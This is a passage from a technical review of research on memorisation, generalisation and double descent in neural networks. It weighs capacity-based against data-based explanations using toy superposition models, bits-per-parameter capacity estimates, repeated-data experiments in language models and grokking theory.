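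A dimensionality of m/T shows that the examples share the space evenly, but it doesn't show that the network can reproduce them. Shi and colleagues note that the dimensionalities of all the stored items can add up to no more than m, the number of hidden dimensions. With two hidden dimensions, the average for an example therefore has to fall at least as fast as 2/T, whatever the network does. Vectors of equal length scattered at random around a circle would also score close to 2/T when T is large.

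The larger polygons in these experiments probably could not reproduce their examples exactly. Each AdamW update changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, and the learning rates in this schedule add up to about 25, so a parameter can move only about that far during training. A typical active feature has a value of about 0.27 after rescaling, so exact recall needs typical biases of about −12 for 30 examples and −140 for 100. The trained hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples, which fits this limit, although Henighan and colleagues do not give this explanation.

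### Polygon, muddle, pentagon

With small training sets, the dimensionality of the examples follows m/T, while the dimensionalities of the features are small. In some runs, the points lie on two circles of different sizes instead of forming a perfect polygon, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to failed optimisation. Elhage and colleagues had already found that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to optimise than models with three.

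With about 5,000 or more training examples, five features have a high dimensionality and form a pentagon, while the network largely ignores the other 9,995. The dimensionality of the five is noticeably below 2/5, probably because thousands of very short columns together add a good deal to the sum in the denominator. The hidden vectors of the examples now also form a pentagon, because almost every example contains at most one of the five features. The features are so rare that about 99.5% of examples contain none of the five.

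Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither description fits. Examples and features both have low dimensionality, and the plots have no clear shape. The hidden vectors shrink rapidly as T increases over this range, then level off once the pentagon has formed. Adam Jermyn, who repeated the experiment, saw some networks in this range learn features briefly and lose them before training ended. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later traced at least part of these unclear results to optimisation failure.

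Calling the polygon a failure to learn the structure of the data may be misleading, because a training set of 50 examples fits two descriptions about equally well. It could have come from 10,000 rare features that combine at random, or from 50 features that each occur once. The second description is shorter, and it can be shown to be wrong only with new examples, which contain the old features in new combinations.

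Learning the five features in the pentagon also barely reduces the test loss. Each example has a squared length of 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Each feature contributes one ten-thousandth of the squared length on average, so a network that recovers five features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest has a test loss of 0.9995. "Generalising" here means that the hidden layer stores features, not that the network reconstructs new examples well.

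### The bump in test loss

For each training set size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random samples and averaged their test losses. The average has a clear bump between the polygon and the pentagon.

The data contain no label noise, since the target for each example is the example itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to compression. Two hidden units cannot represent 10,000 features without some reconstruction error, and this error acts like label noise, as a missing feature can in linear regression.

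The bump in test loss is small: the highest losses in the paper are about 1.01, or 1% worse than a network that outputs only zeros. A loss above 1 means that the network adds false signals to its output. The switch from storing data points to storing features does not require this. A network could in principle lose its data-point features, output zeros for a while and then learn five features without its test loss ever rising above 1. The bump appears because the trained networks in between still respond to new examples, but incorrectly.

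The bump's height also depends on training. In networks with four hidden units, which are easier to optimise, weaker weight decay made the bump larger and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it. Longer training also made the bump larger. Weight decay also shrinks the peak in linear regression, so these results do not show that the bump depends on the hidden layer. They cover only test loss, so they also do not show whether the networks with a weight decay of 1.0 still switched from storing examples to representing features.

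To check whether the bump occurred only with two hidden units, Henighan and colleagues varied T and m together, again training four networks for each combination. They found regions where adding data raised the test loss and regions where adding hidden units did. Their map, like Nakkiran and colleagues', shows only test loss, so it cannot separate the capacity explanation from the data explanation.

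### When some examples appear more than once

A single hidden layer can store both training examples and features. At Henighan and colleagues' suggestion, Jermyn repeated certain examples within a large training set. In a run with 30,000 training examples, one of which appeared five times, the network stored that example and four features instead of the five features it would otherwise have learned. When several examples were repeated, each one displaced a feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and no features.

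Jermyn explains this with a rough comparison of benefits. Let N be the number of features and A the typical value of an active one. A feature occurs in T(1 − S) examples, so learning it reduces the total loss by about A × T(1 − S). An example has N(1 − S) active features. If it appears R times, memorising it reduces the total loss by about R × A × N(1 − S). Memorising therefore pays when

R > T/N

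up to a constant factor. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, T/N is 3.

The results partly matched this rule. When T/N was large, the boundary between memorised and unmemorised examples lay close to R = 0.4 T/N. When T/N was small, memorising took more than T/N repeats. According to the formula, sparsity should make no difference, but the experiment hardly tests this because Jermyn's two settings (10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and 1,000 features at 0.99) both have about ten active features per example.

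In these runs, the width of the network seems to set how many features or examples it can represent, which is about five for two hidden units. The data then determine which features or examples those are. This fits poorly with a simple version of the capacity explanation, because a network that had learned features could still store an example if the example was common enough.

### Two replications

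Jermyn also replicated the main experiment with two hidden units. The polygon, the muddle and the pentagon appeared in the same order, and the sizes of the weights and biases behaved similarly. In Jermyn's networks, the biases were smaller overall than the weights for the smallest training sets, larger for somewhat bigger ones, and smaller again once the networks had learned features. The polygon construction predicts the first of these changes, because its biases grow with the square of the radius and overtake the weights at seven examples.

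The numbers did not match, however.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Muddle begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in between | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

A loss of 5,000 means the network's output is typically about 70 times as long as the example it should reproduce. Jermyn's largest biases were also about three times those in the paper. Repeated runs gave the same differences, and Jermyn could not find their source despite following the published description as closely as possible. Henighan and colleagues replied that some training setting must differ, but they did not know which. They were not very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists, not exactly where it occurs.

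That is reasonable for their purpose, but the boundary's location is important for deciding what causes the change. Both groups used the same number of parameters, the same sparsity and the same kind of data. The capacity explanation (if training runs long enough to fill the network) and the data explanation both predict the same boundary in the two sets of runs, but features appeared at four times as many examples in Jermyn's runs. If a training setting caused the difference, training can move the boundary by at least that factor. The difference could also come from a mistake in either group's code, so it is weaker evidence than a deliberate experiment would provide.

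Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, tested whether the result depends on the details of the network. Hobbhahn used 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99 and again found double descent, with very similar polygons and pentagons, but the peak came at about a tenth as many examples. The network also had a tenth as many parameters, so we can't tell from this shift alone what caused it.

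The peak remained after two larger changes. In one, Hobbhahn gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and put a ReLU between them, which is closer to the layers of a real network. Because the ReLU prevents negative hidden activations, the network learned biases that shifted the circle of stored examples into the positive quarter of the plane, where the ReLU cut it into a horseshoe. In the other, Hobbhahn replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict the next token. The test loss still peaked, and the test accuracy roughly mirrored it.

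These results make it unlikely that the transition depends on tied weights or squared error. But all the networks learned from the same kind of synthetic data, with independent and equally rare features, and this may matter more than the architecture.

### Does the number of parameters predict the change?

The counting rule from linear regression does not carry over directly to the toy network, because each example sets 10,000 targets instead of one.

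Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, distinguish the number of parameters needed to fit training labels from the number needed to reconstruct the training examples. Fitting one label for each of n examples means solving n equations, which generally takes at least n parameters. If each example is a list of d numbers, reconstructing all of the examples means solving dn equations, which generally takes at least dn parameters. They tested both rules on a model with random, fixed features and 100 images of 3,072 numbers each. The model fitted the labels once it had about 100 parameters. Recovering the images from its weights became possible only when it had on the order of 307,200 parameters.

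The toy network's polygons broke down at about 700 examples in one set of runs and 100 in the other, and features had appeared by 5,000 or 20,000. Neither of two simple rules predicts this threshold from the network's 30,000 parameters. The reconstruction rule seems the right one because the network has to output whole examples, but it puts the threshold at 30,000 / 10,000 = 3 examples, and the trained networks formed clean polygons with far more corners than that. Equating parameters with examples, as in linear regression, puts the threshold at 30,000, which is too high.

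The count of 3 fails because most of the equations are easy to satisfy. About 9,990 of the 10,000 targets in each example are zero, and the ReLU outputs zero for any negative number, so a sufficiently negative bias can meet a feature's zero targets in many examples at once. If we count only the ten or so nonzero targets, the threshold becomes 30,000 / 10 = 3,000 examples. This falls in the muddled range in both sets of runs, but those ranges are so wide that the match is weak evidence for this count.

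The capacity explanation rests on a count of bits. Specifying which of the 10,000 features are active in an example takes about 114 bits on average. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure that Morris and colleagues measured for small language models, the toy network could hold 108,000 bits, or about 950 examples. That is fairly close to the 700 at which Henighan and colleagues' polygons broke down, but more than nine times Jermyn's figure. The estimate also leaves out the values of the active features, and nobody has shown that a constant measured on transformers applies to a network with two hidden units.

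Going from two hidden units to four increases the number of parameters from 30,000 to 50,000, so it should move the boundary to about 1.7 times as many examples, whether we count nonzero targets or bits. The data explanation predicts no such shift.

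## The case for capacity: models generalise when they can no longer memorise every example

According to the capacity explanation, a network learns what its training examples have in common because it no longer has room to store each one separately. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work.

Suppose a model can hold 3.6 million bits, and each training example contains 704 bits. Suppose a general rule takes 500,000 bits to store but saves 200 bits on every example. With 4,000 examples, the model can store each example separately in 2.8 million bits, or store the rule and the remaining details in 2.5 million. Both solutions bring the training loss to zero, so learning the rule does not lower it further. With 10,000 examples, neither solution fits. Storing examples separately leaves 3.4 million bits of the data unpredicted, while using the rule leaves 1.9 million, so learning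 the rule now lowers the training loss.

This would explain why the change happens only once the model is full. It would also explain the peak in test error, because a nearly full model has used almost all its capacity on details that do not recur in new examples.

The argument has a condition, however. Let C be the model's capacity in bits, b the bits in each example, g the cost of storing the rule and s the saving per example. The rule lowers the training loss only when the model is full and the rule has paid for itself, so

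n* = the larger of C/b and g/s

In the example, C/b is about 5,100 and g/s is 2,500, so capacity determines when the change happens. If the rule took two million bits to store instead, g/s would be 10,000. The model would fill up at 5,100 examples but gain nothing from the rule until it had nearly twice as many. The pure capacity explanation therefore assumes that the data contain regularities compact enough to be worth storing by the time the model is full.

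### Measuring capacity in bits

To test the explanation, researchers need to know how much a model can store. A model that gives a string probability q can compress it to about −log₂ q bits, so a model that has memorised a string can encode it in very few. Morris and colleagues use this to define the unintended memorisation of a training example:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

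When both models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives the shorter code. Suppose a passage takes 250 bits to encode with the reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, and 90 bits with the trained model. The trained model then has 160 bits of unintended memorisation. If the passage took 260 bits with the trained model, unintended memorisation would be zero.

With real text, the result depends on the reference model, and a weak one makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by first training models on the random 64-token strings described earlier. No general knowledge can shorten such a string below 704 bits, so any saving must come from memorisation.

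They trained GPT-style transformers for a million steps each on increasingly large sets of random strings. Total bits memorised rose with set size and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when the models used 16-bit numbers (the bfloat16 format) and 3.83 when they used 32-bit numbers. Doubling the size of each number added only about 9% to the capacity.

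A model with 6.86 million parameters had a measured capacity of 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision, or 3.66 bits per parameter. (One passage in the preprint gives about 3.6 million bits, but that would be only half a bit per parameter, so the table of results is more reliable.) At 704 bits per string, this is enough for about 35,650 random strings. In the linear regressions described earlier, the threshold came when the number of examples equalled the number of parameters. That rule would put this transformer's threshold at 6.86 million strings, 192 times as many as its measured capacity allows. Even if each token is counted as a separate example, the model needs about three parameters per token rather than one.

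The plateau shows the total amount the model can store, but not how the model divides that capacity between examples. If the same model were trained on 100,000 random strings, it could store about 36% of their content. It might store 36% of the strings perfectly and none of the others, or part of every string.

### Two reasons why test loss can fall after the peak

Morris and colleagues found that test loss peaks roughly when the information in the training data exceeds the model's capacity in bits. A model with twice as many parameters should therefore reach its peak with about twice as much data. The capacity explanation predicts that the change in representation will shift in the same way, but the peak also shifts this way in linear regression with fixed features, where the representation cannot change.

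Test loss also peaks for models trained on random strings, which have no common patterns to learn. The best possible test loss on fresh random strings is 11 bits per token, which a model gets by treating every token as equally likely. A model that has memorised its training set may instead make confident predictions about new strings. If it wrongly gives one token a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly, its loss on that token is about 17.6 bits. When the training set contains far more strings than the model can store, the model has to become less confident, and its loss moves back towards 11 bits. The fall after the peak shows only that harmful memorisation has ended.

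With real text, the loss can also fall because the model learns something useful. Morris and colleagues trained models on passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Unintended memorisation rose until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to generalise. This fits their theory of forced sharing, but the theory is still a conjecture. They measured losses and code lengths, and did not inspect the hidden layers to see whether shared features had replaced stored examples, as happened in the toy network.

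The point at which a model fills up is also harder to determine for text. A random string always contains 704 bits, but the number of bits in an English passage depends on how well the model already predicts English. At 6 bits per token, a model with one million parameters would fill up after about 9,400 passages of 64 tokens. At 4 bits per token, it would fill up after about 14,100. A model that goes from 6 bits per token to 4 by learning which words are common has already begun to share information between passages, which delays the point at which it fills up. Applying the formula n* = C/b to text therefore requires first knowing how much the model has generalised.

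The preprint's abstract says that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter but drops the word "grokking", saying only that unintended memorisation decreases as models begin to generalise. The new wording seems more accurate, because grokking is delayed generalisation during training on one fixed dataset, whereas these experiments compare separate models trained on datasets of different sizes.

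### Do small models share information when they have to?

Comparing related facts with unrelated ones tests the conjecture more directly. If a network is too small to store a set of unrelated facts but can store an equally large set of related facts, it must be using the relationships.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on synthetic facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact. In the unrelated set, they chose each object at random. In a symmetric set, every fact came with its reverse, so if A was a sibling of B, B was a sibling of A. A third set had a relation that followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent".

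For datasets of 360 facts or more, the related facts fitted into narrower networks than the unrelated ones. This is good evidence that a transformer can make up for limited capacity by using regularities in its data. But Basareh and colleagues tested recall only on the training facts, so the result does not show that the networks could infer unseen facts.

The result also depended on training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, related and unrelated facts needed networks of the same width. Related facts needed narrower networks once they also tuned the weight decay and how the learning rate fell during training. Limited capacity alone was therefore not enough to make the networks use the relationships, because the optimiser also had to be able to find a solution that used them.

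These experiments also give a second estimate of capacity, though it depends heavily on which parameters one counts. The largest unrelated set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact requires choosing one entity, which takes about 14 bits, so the set contains about 700,000 bits. The narrowest network that could recall it had about 316,000 parameters in its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity, and 4,617 in its attention and feed-forward layers. Counting all of these gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, while leaving out the embedding table gives an implausible 152.

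Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, and also that storage levels off at about two bits per parameter. Both can be true because each new entity adds a row to the embedding table, so the total number of parameters grows with the dataset even when the width hardly changes.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, obtained a third, much lower estimate by applying the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer transformers that learned random labels for pairs of numbers.

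| Experiment | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random token strings | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random token strings | 3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for pairs of numbers | 0.785 |

These numbers measure slightly different things. Basareh and colleagues, for example, require perfect recall, while the other two groups give credit for partial memorisation. But the range matters when someone applies a constant from one kind of network to another. The estimate that the toy network could store about 950 examples used 3.6 bits per parameter. At 0.785 bits, the estimate falls to about 200. The two sets of toy runs left the polygon stage at about 700 and 100 examples, so a bit count this uncertain is little help in judging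 which set fits the capacity explanation.

### Models that generalise with room to spare

Song and Ye also tested whether a model has to run out of room before it generalises. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half of all the possible pairs for training and the other half for testing. To memorise the training answers as if they were random, a model needs about

½ p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2) bits

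For p = 113, there are 6,328 answers at 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with about 55,200 parameters should be able to store them.

Some of the results support the capacity explanation. For several primes, including 113, the smallest models that reached near-perfect accuracy on both the training and test pairs were slightly too small to memorise the answers, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

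But somewhat larger models, which had enough room for the whole list, also generalised without memorising it first. Even larger models memorised the training answers first and generalised later, though they had plenty of room left. Models therefore don't need to run out of capacity to generalise, at least on this task.

Song and Ye found that the relative speeds of memorising and generalising were a better guide. They measured how long each model took to learn random labels with the same number of bits as the division answers. If f is the number of bits to be memorised divided by the model's capacity, the time in epochs was roughly

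12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

A model that needed half of its capacity to memorise its training data would take about 3,100 epochs to do so, compared with 37 for a model that needed a tenth. Memorising therefore becomes very slow long before it becomes impossible, which gives the model time to learn the general solution first.

The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which models began to memorise first. Across ten primes, the rank correlation was 0.988, although the predicted size was typically about 48% too large. Adding the size at which the times were equal to a prediction based on capacity alone also improved that prediction. Ten primes is a small sample, and the error changed with the training settings, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

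These results suggest a weaker version of the capacity explanation, in which limited capacity encourages generalisation by slowing memorisation. This version no longer predicts a change when the model is full. It also makes the location of the change depend on how quickly training finds the general solution, which the number of bits in the dataset does not determine.

### Repeated text in language models

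If memorised examples and general knowledge compete for the same capacity, giving a model more to memorise should damage its general abilities. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, using language models that were each trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw only once, and 10% came from repeats of a small subset, such as 1% of the data repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

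Repeating a lot of text a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny amount very many times, but repetition between these extremes did the most. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times raised the test loss of a model with 800 million parameters nearly to that of one with 340 million. The damage peaked around where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which resembles an interpolation threshold for that subset alone. In runs with 90% repeated data, the test loss could also fall, rise and fall again during training.

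Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain why a model would accept so much damage. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose that memorising the repeated text brings the loss on that 10% to zero but makes the model as bad as the smaller one on everything else. The average training loss is then

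0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even at the cost of half the model's effective size.

The calculation shows that this trade-off would be worthwhile, but not why the damage should be so large. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that, in the middle range, the model can memorise the repeated text only by using a large fraction of its capacity. The later capacity estimates allow a rough check. The repeated subset had 100 million tokens. At 2.0 nats each, they contain about 290 million bits, while a model with 800 million parameters should hold about 2.9 billion bits at 3.6 per parameter. Memorising the subset would therefore take about a tenth of the model's capacity, yet the damage was equivalent to losing more than half of its parameters.

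The true share could be larger, because models reach their full capacity only after seeing each fact many times. Basareh and colleagues report that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a capacity of two bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times, but only one bit when they saw it 100 times. At one bit per parameter, the subset would take up 36% of the model. This estimate makes the suspicion plausible, but nobody measured the capacity per parameter in these models.

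### Does the peak follow the amount of repeated text?

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with modern training budgets. Hernandez and colleagues had given every model the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained. The new study trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. Repeats again made up 10% of the training tokens.

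The peak was still there, and the worst repeat counts raised test loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Increases of this size can waste a lot of computation. For the largest model at the standard training length, the worst repeat count did no better than a model trained without repeats using about two-thirds of the computation.

The location of the peak is harder to reconcile with a fixed capacity per parameter. The smallest model did worst with a subset of 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times, and the largest with a subset of 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but its worst subset was ninety times as large. If the worst subset were the one that filled a fixed share of capacity, it should have been only about ten times as large.

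The subsets were also small compared with the models. At the largest model's test loss of about 3.0 nats per token, 4.5 million tokens contain about 20 million bits. This is 1.6% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 6% at one bit per parameter. The share is even lower for the smallest model.

Chudnovsky and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from a quarter of the standard amount to four times as much, and the most harmful repeat count stayed about the same. Since repeats always made up 10% of the tokens, the longest run had 16 times as much distinct repeated text as the shortest at the same repeat count, but the model had the same number of parameters. The peak therefore seems to track how often each document is repeated more closely than how much repeated text the model has to store.

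A simpler statistical effect can produce a similar peak. Suppose we estimate an average from n examples that each appear once and d examples that each appear r times. If a single example has an error variance of one, the variance of the estimate is

(n + r²d) / (n + rd)²

With 90 examples that appear once and one that appears ten times, this is 0.019, about the same as for only 53 distinct examples. The ten copies share the same error, so it doesn't average out.

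In a regression with many features, repeating an example more often does more damage, but a small set of repeated examples can distort the weights along only a few directions. The damage is therefore greatest when the set is large enough to affect many directions and each example is repeated often enough to matter. Chudnovsky and colleagues found such a peak in linear regressions that included only some of the relevant features. These regressions have no hidden layer, so this peak, too, is not evidence of a change in representation.

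### Damage to copying and induction heads

Hernandez and colleagues also looked for changes inside their models. They focused on copying, a simple form of generalisation because the same procedure works on any text. Transformers can copy with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If "ter" followed "Pot" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "ter" more likely when "Pot" appears again.

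To test copying, they measured the loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeated data. On ordinary test text, the same repetition did no more harm than making the model 1.15 times smaller. In two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data, the loss at the double descent peak did not improve as the model saw more copies of the paragraph.

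Training on repeated data made predictions of individual words worse. When the name "Dursley" appeared for the second time, a normal two-layer model gave the correct final token a probability of 92%, while a model trained with repeated data gave it 10%.

Hernandez and colleagues then measured how strongly attention heads attended to the right earlier position in repeated random strings. With 3% repeated data, this score fell to that of a normal model about 1.5 times smaller on average, although they report two times smaller elsewhere in the paper. Repetition damaged this score disproportionately mainly when the fraction of repeated data was low, but it damaged copying disproportionately at every fraction they tested.

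This evidence is more relevant to representations than a peak in test loss, since it concerns a known mechanism inside the model. It fits the idea that memorised text displaces general mechanisms, much as repeated examples displaced features in the toy network. But Hernandez and colleagues did not locate the memorised text or measure how many parameters it used. They also found no clear evidence, when they looked, that the induction heads had become weaker or that other heads were interfering with them. So the damage to copying is well supported, but competition for capacity is only one possible cause.

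Fine-tuning results give some support to the idea that memorisation and generalisation compete for capacity. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 90% repeated text, at the repeat count that did the most harm. On ordinary text, these models did only as well as normal models 73 times smaller. During further training on Python code, they soon forgot most of the repeated text, and they ended up doing as well on Python as models 1.6 times smaller that had trained on it from scratch. The two figures come from different test data, but most of the harm seems to have disappeared, as we would expect if the memorised text had been taking up space. The new training could also have repaired the models in other ways, and the remaining harm suggests that occupied storage may not be the whole cause.

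## The case for data: features appear once the sample reveals them

According to the data explanation, a network first stores whole examples because a small sample does not show which of their parts matter separately. A feature that appears in only one of the toy network's training examples appears there with about ten others, so one direction for the whole group can lower the training loss as much as separate directions would. A larger network would have the same problem because the information is missing from the sample.

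A second example with feature A will usually contain different companions. After k sightings, the average number of other features that have accompanied A every time is about

N(1 − S)ᵏ

where N is the number of features and S is the sparsity. With 10,000 features and a sparsity of 0.999, this is 10 after one sighting and 0.01 after two, so two sightings isolate a feature about 99% of the time. If features are ten times as common (S = 0.99), it takes three. The companions do have to vary. If A and B always occur together, a thousand examples separate them no better than one.

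This argument is hard to fault as a lower limit on the data needed, since it applies to any learner that does not know the features in advance. But it does not show that a network will learn a feature as soon as the sample reveals it, and the toy networks needed to see a feature more than two or three times.

### Jermyn's two tests

Henighan and colleagues offered Jermyn two hypotheses. One was that features appear when storing examples in superposition fails, for instance because weight decay stops the weights from growing large enough. The other was the data explanation.

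Under the first hypothesis, stronger weight decay should make memorising fail sooner, so features should appear in smaller training sets. Jermyn trained networks with different weight decay rates, but the jump in the features' dimensionality that marks this change did not appear to move.

To test the second hypothesis, Jermyn varied the sparsity. A feature should appear about T(1 − S) times in T examples, so if sightings are what counts, the jump should always come at the same value of T(1 − S). It did. Networks trained at very different sparsities began to represent features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, which gives

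n* = 10 / (1 − S)

A feature appears on average 10 times in 10,000 examples at a sparsity of 0.999, or in 1,000 examples at 0.99. The main experiments used 0.999, and their onsets of 5,000 and 20,000 examples correspond to 5 and 20 sightings, so the ten-sighting rule is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

Jermyn called the result suggestive but doubted that it was a complete explanation. In networks with more hidden units, the curves for different sparsities lined up less well. The highest feature dimensionality also fell as the training set grew beyond the jump, which the hypothesis does not explain.

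### Other rules that fit the same results

At least two other rules predict much the same onsets. One is the capacity explanation's count of parameters against nonzero targets. A toy network with m hidden units has (m + 1)N parameters, and each example has about N(1 − S) nonzero targets. The two totals are equal when

T = (m + 1)N / (N(1 − S)) = (m + 1) / (1 − S)

The number of features cancels, so with two hidden units the threshold comes at three sightings per feature, whatever the sparsity. The capacity explanation therefore also predicts that the curves for different sparsities line up, but at three sightings instead of ten. The observed onsets range from 5 to 20, so that difference is not decisive.

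Under the other rule, the change happens when there are as many examples as features (T = N). This follows from Jermyn's rule for repeated examples, R > T/N. An ordinary example appears once (R = 1), so features become the better choice once T exceeds N.

The table gives the training set size at which each rule predicts that features will appear.

| Rule | N = 10,000, S = 0.999, m = 2 | N = 1,000, S = 0.99, m = 2 | N = 10,000, S = 0.99, m = 2 | N = 10,000, S = 0.999, m = 4 |
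|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sightings per feature | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One parameter per nonzero target | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 5,000 |
| One example per feature | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first column shows the main experiment, and the second shows Hobbhahn's version, which has a tenth as many features, each ten times as common. All three rules predict the tenfold shift that Hobbhahn found, so that result cannot distinguish between them.

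The third column, where only the sparsity changes, separates the sightings rule from the rule of one example per feature. Jermyn's sparsity test does this too, provided the number of features stayed fixed. To separate the sightings rule from the parameter rule, an experimenter has to change the number of hidden units, as in the last column, and check whether the onset stays at ten sightings. The poorer alignment in Jermyn's larger networks doesn't distinguish these two rules. Both predict that different sparsities should line up at any given width, so the misalignment counts slightly against both.

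### Features that the sample reveals but the network leaves out

Jermyn's experiment with repeated examples shows that a model may not represent a feature even if the feature appears many times in the training data. In the run with 30,000 training examples, an example that appeared five times displaced a feature that had appeared about 30 times, three times as often as the rule requires.

Jermyn's comparison of benefits explains why. Storing the repeated example helps the network reproduce about 50 active values in the training set, while storing the feature helps with only 30. What the network stores seems to depend on how much each item reduces the loss, which is only partly determined by how often the item appears. Diffusion models are also most likely to copy images that are repeated in their training data.

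The other 9,995 features had also appeared about 30 times each, and the network represented none of them. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so the sample revealed every feature. They used 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. As they increased the width, the first group grew until it included every feature.

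Their explanation compares two costs. Leaving a feature out costs more the more often it is active. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of features active at once and shrinks as the network gets wider. With E active features on average, the costs balance at a width of roughly

m* ~ E log(N/E)

up to a constant factor. For the data in the main toy experiment, with ten active features out of 10,000, this is about 70 hidden units. A network with two is far below that, so no amount of data would lead it to represent most of the features. The data explanation is therefore at best an account of when features first appear. Width limits how many can follow.

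Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, as in real data, and found that narrow networks tend to represent the most common ones. The data explanation also predicts that networks learn common features first, because a smaller sample contains enough examples of them. If a network must see a feature ten times to learn it, a feature present in one example in 100 becomes learnable at 1,000 examples, and one present in one in 100,000 only at a million. If a network learns common features first, the cause could therefore be the sample, the width or both. The range of frequencies suggests that a real dataset would produce many small transitions, spread over a wide range of sample sizes, instead of one.

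### What the weight-decay result rules out

Weight decay penalises any solution that uses large weights, including one that generalises. If it penalises both the solution that stores examples and the one that generalises, strengthening it need not change which is penalised less. Jermyn's first test may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against explanations in which storing examples becomes too heavily penalised.

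Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory of grokking that compares two mechanisms a network could use to fit the same training set, one that memorises the answers and one that computes them by a general rule. They call a mechanism efficient if it gives the right answers high scores while using small weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because every new example needs its own adjustment. The efficiency of the general rule stays the same, because the rule already gives the right answer for new examples. At some critical dataset size, the two mechanisms are equally efficient.

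Suppose the general rule needs weights with a total squared size of 900 to reach a given score, and memorising needs 0.6 per example. The two cost the same at 1,500 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size is still 1,500. Weight decay has to be present for the theory to work, but its strength cancels out. (Stronger decay also lowers the scores at which training settles, so the cancellation is exact only if the comparison comes out the same at every score.)

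Varma and colleagues tested both parts of the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to measure how large the weights must be to memorise the data. To measure the same for the general rule, they trained others on large datasets and kept those whose answers came almost entirely from the known trigonometric method for this task. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. The results varied a lot between random starts.

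They then took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on smaller subsets of the sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums collapsed, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". The curves of accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, both here and in most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.

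The critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, either in the theory or in these experiments. If the onset does not change with weight decay, that alone is therefore not evidence against a cost explanation.

Varma and colleagues compare two solutions that both fit the training data, but the two solutions in the toy network differ greatly in fit, which makes Jermyn's result more informative. A perfect polygon would remove all the training loss, while the pentagon of five features leaves more than 99.9% of it. The polygon's lower loss must outweigh the penalty on its larger weights, and that balance depends on the strength of the weight decay. Stronger decay should therefore make the polygon collapse sooner. Jermyn's result counts against this simple trade-off if the decay rates were high enough to matter. The original decay of 0.01 was light, but at the same learning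 rates a decay of 0.1 would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 92% over the run.

The critical dataset size is also less definite than the theory suggests. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70% accuracy on unseen ones. Networks that had already learned the general method kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified", because the random initial weights and the course of training affect which mechanisms a network finds.

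### Weight decay when training time is limited

The theory describes which solution a network settles on eventually. Most experiments stop earlier, and then weight decay can make a large difference.

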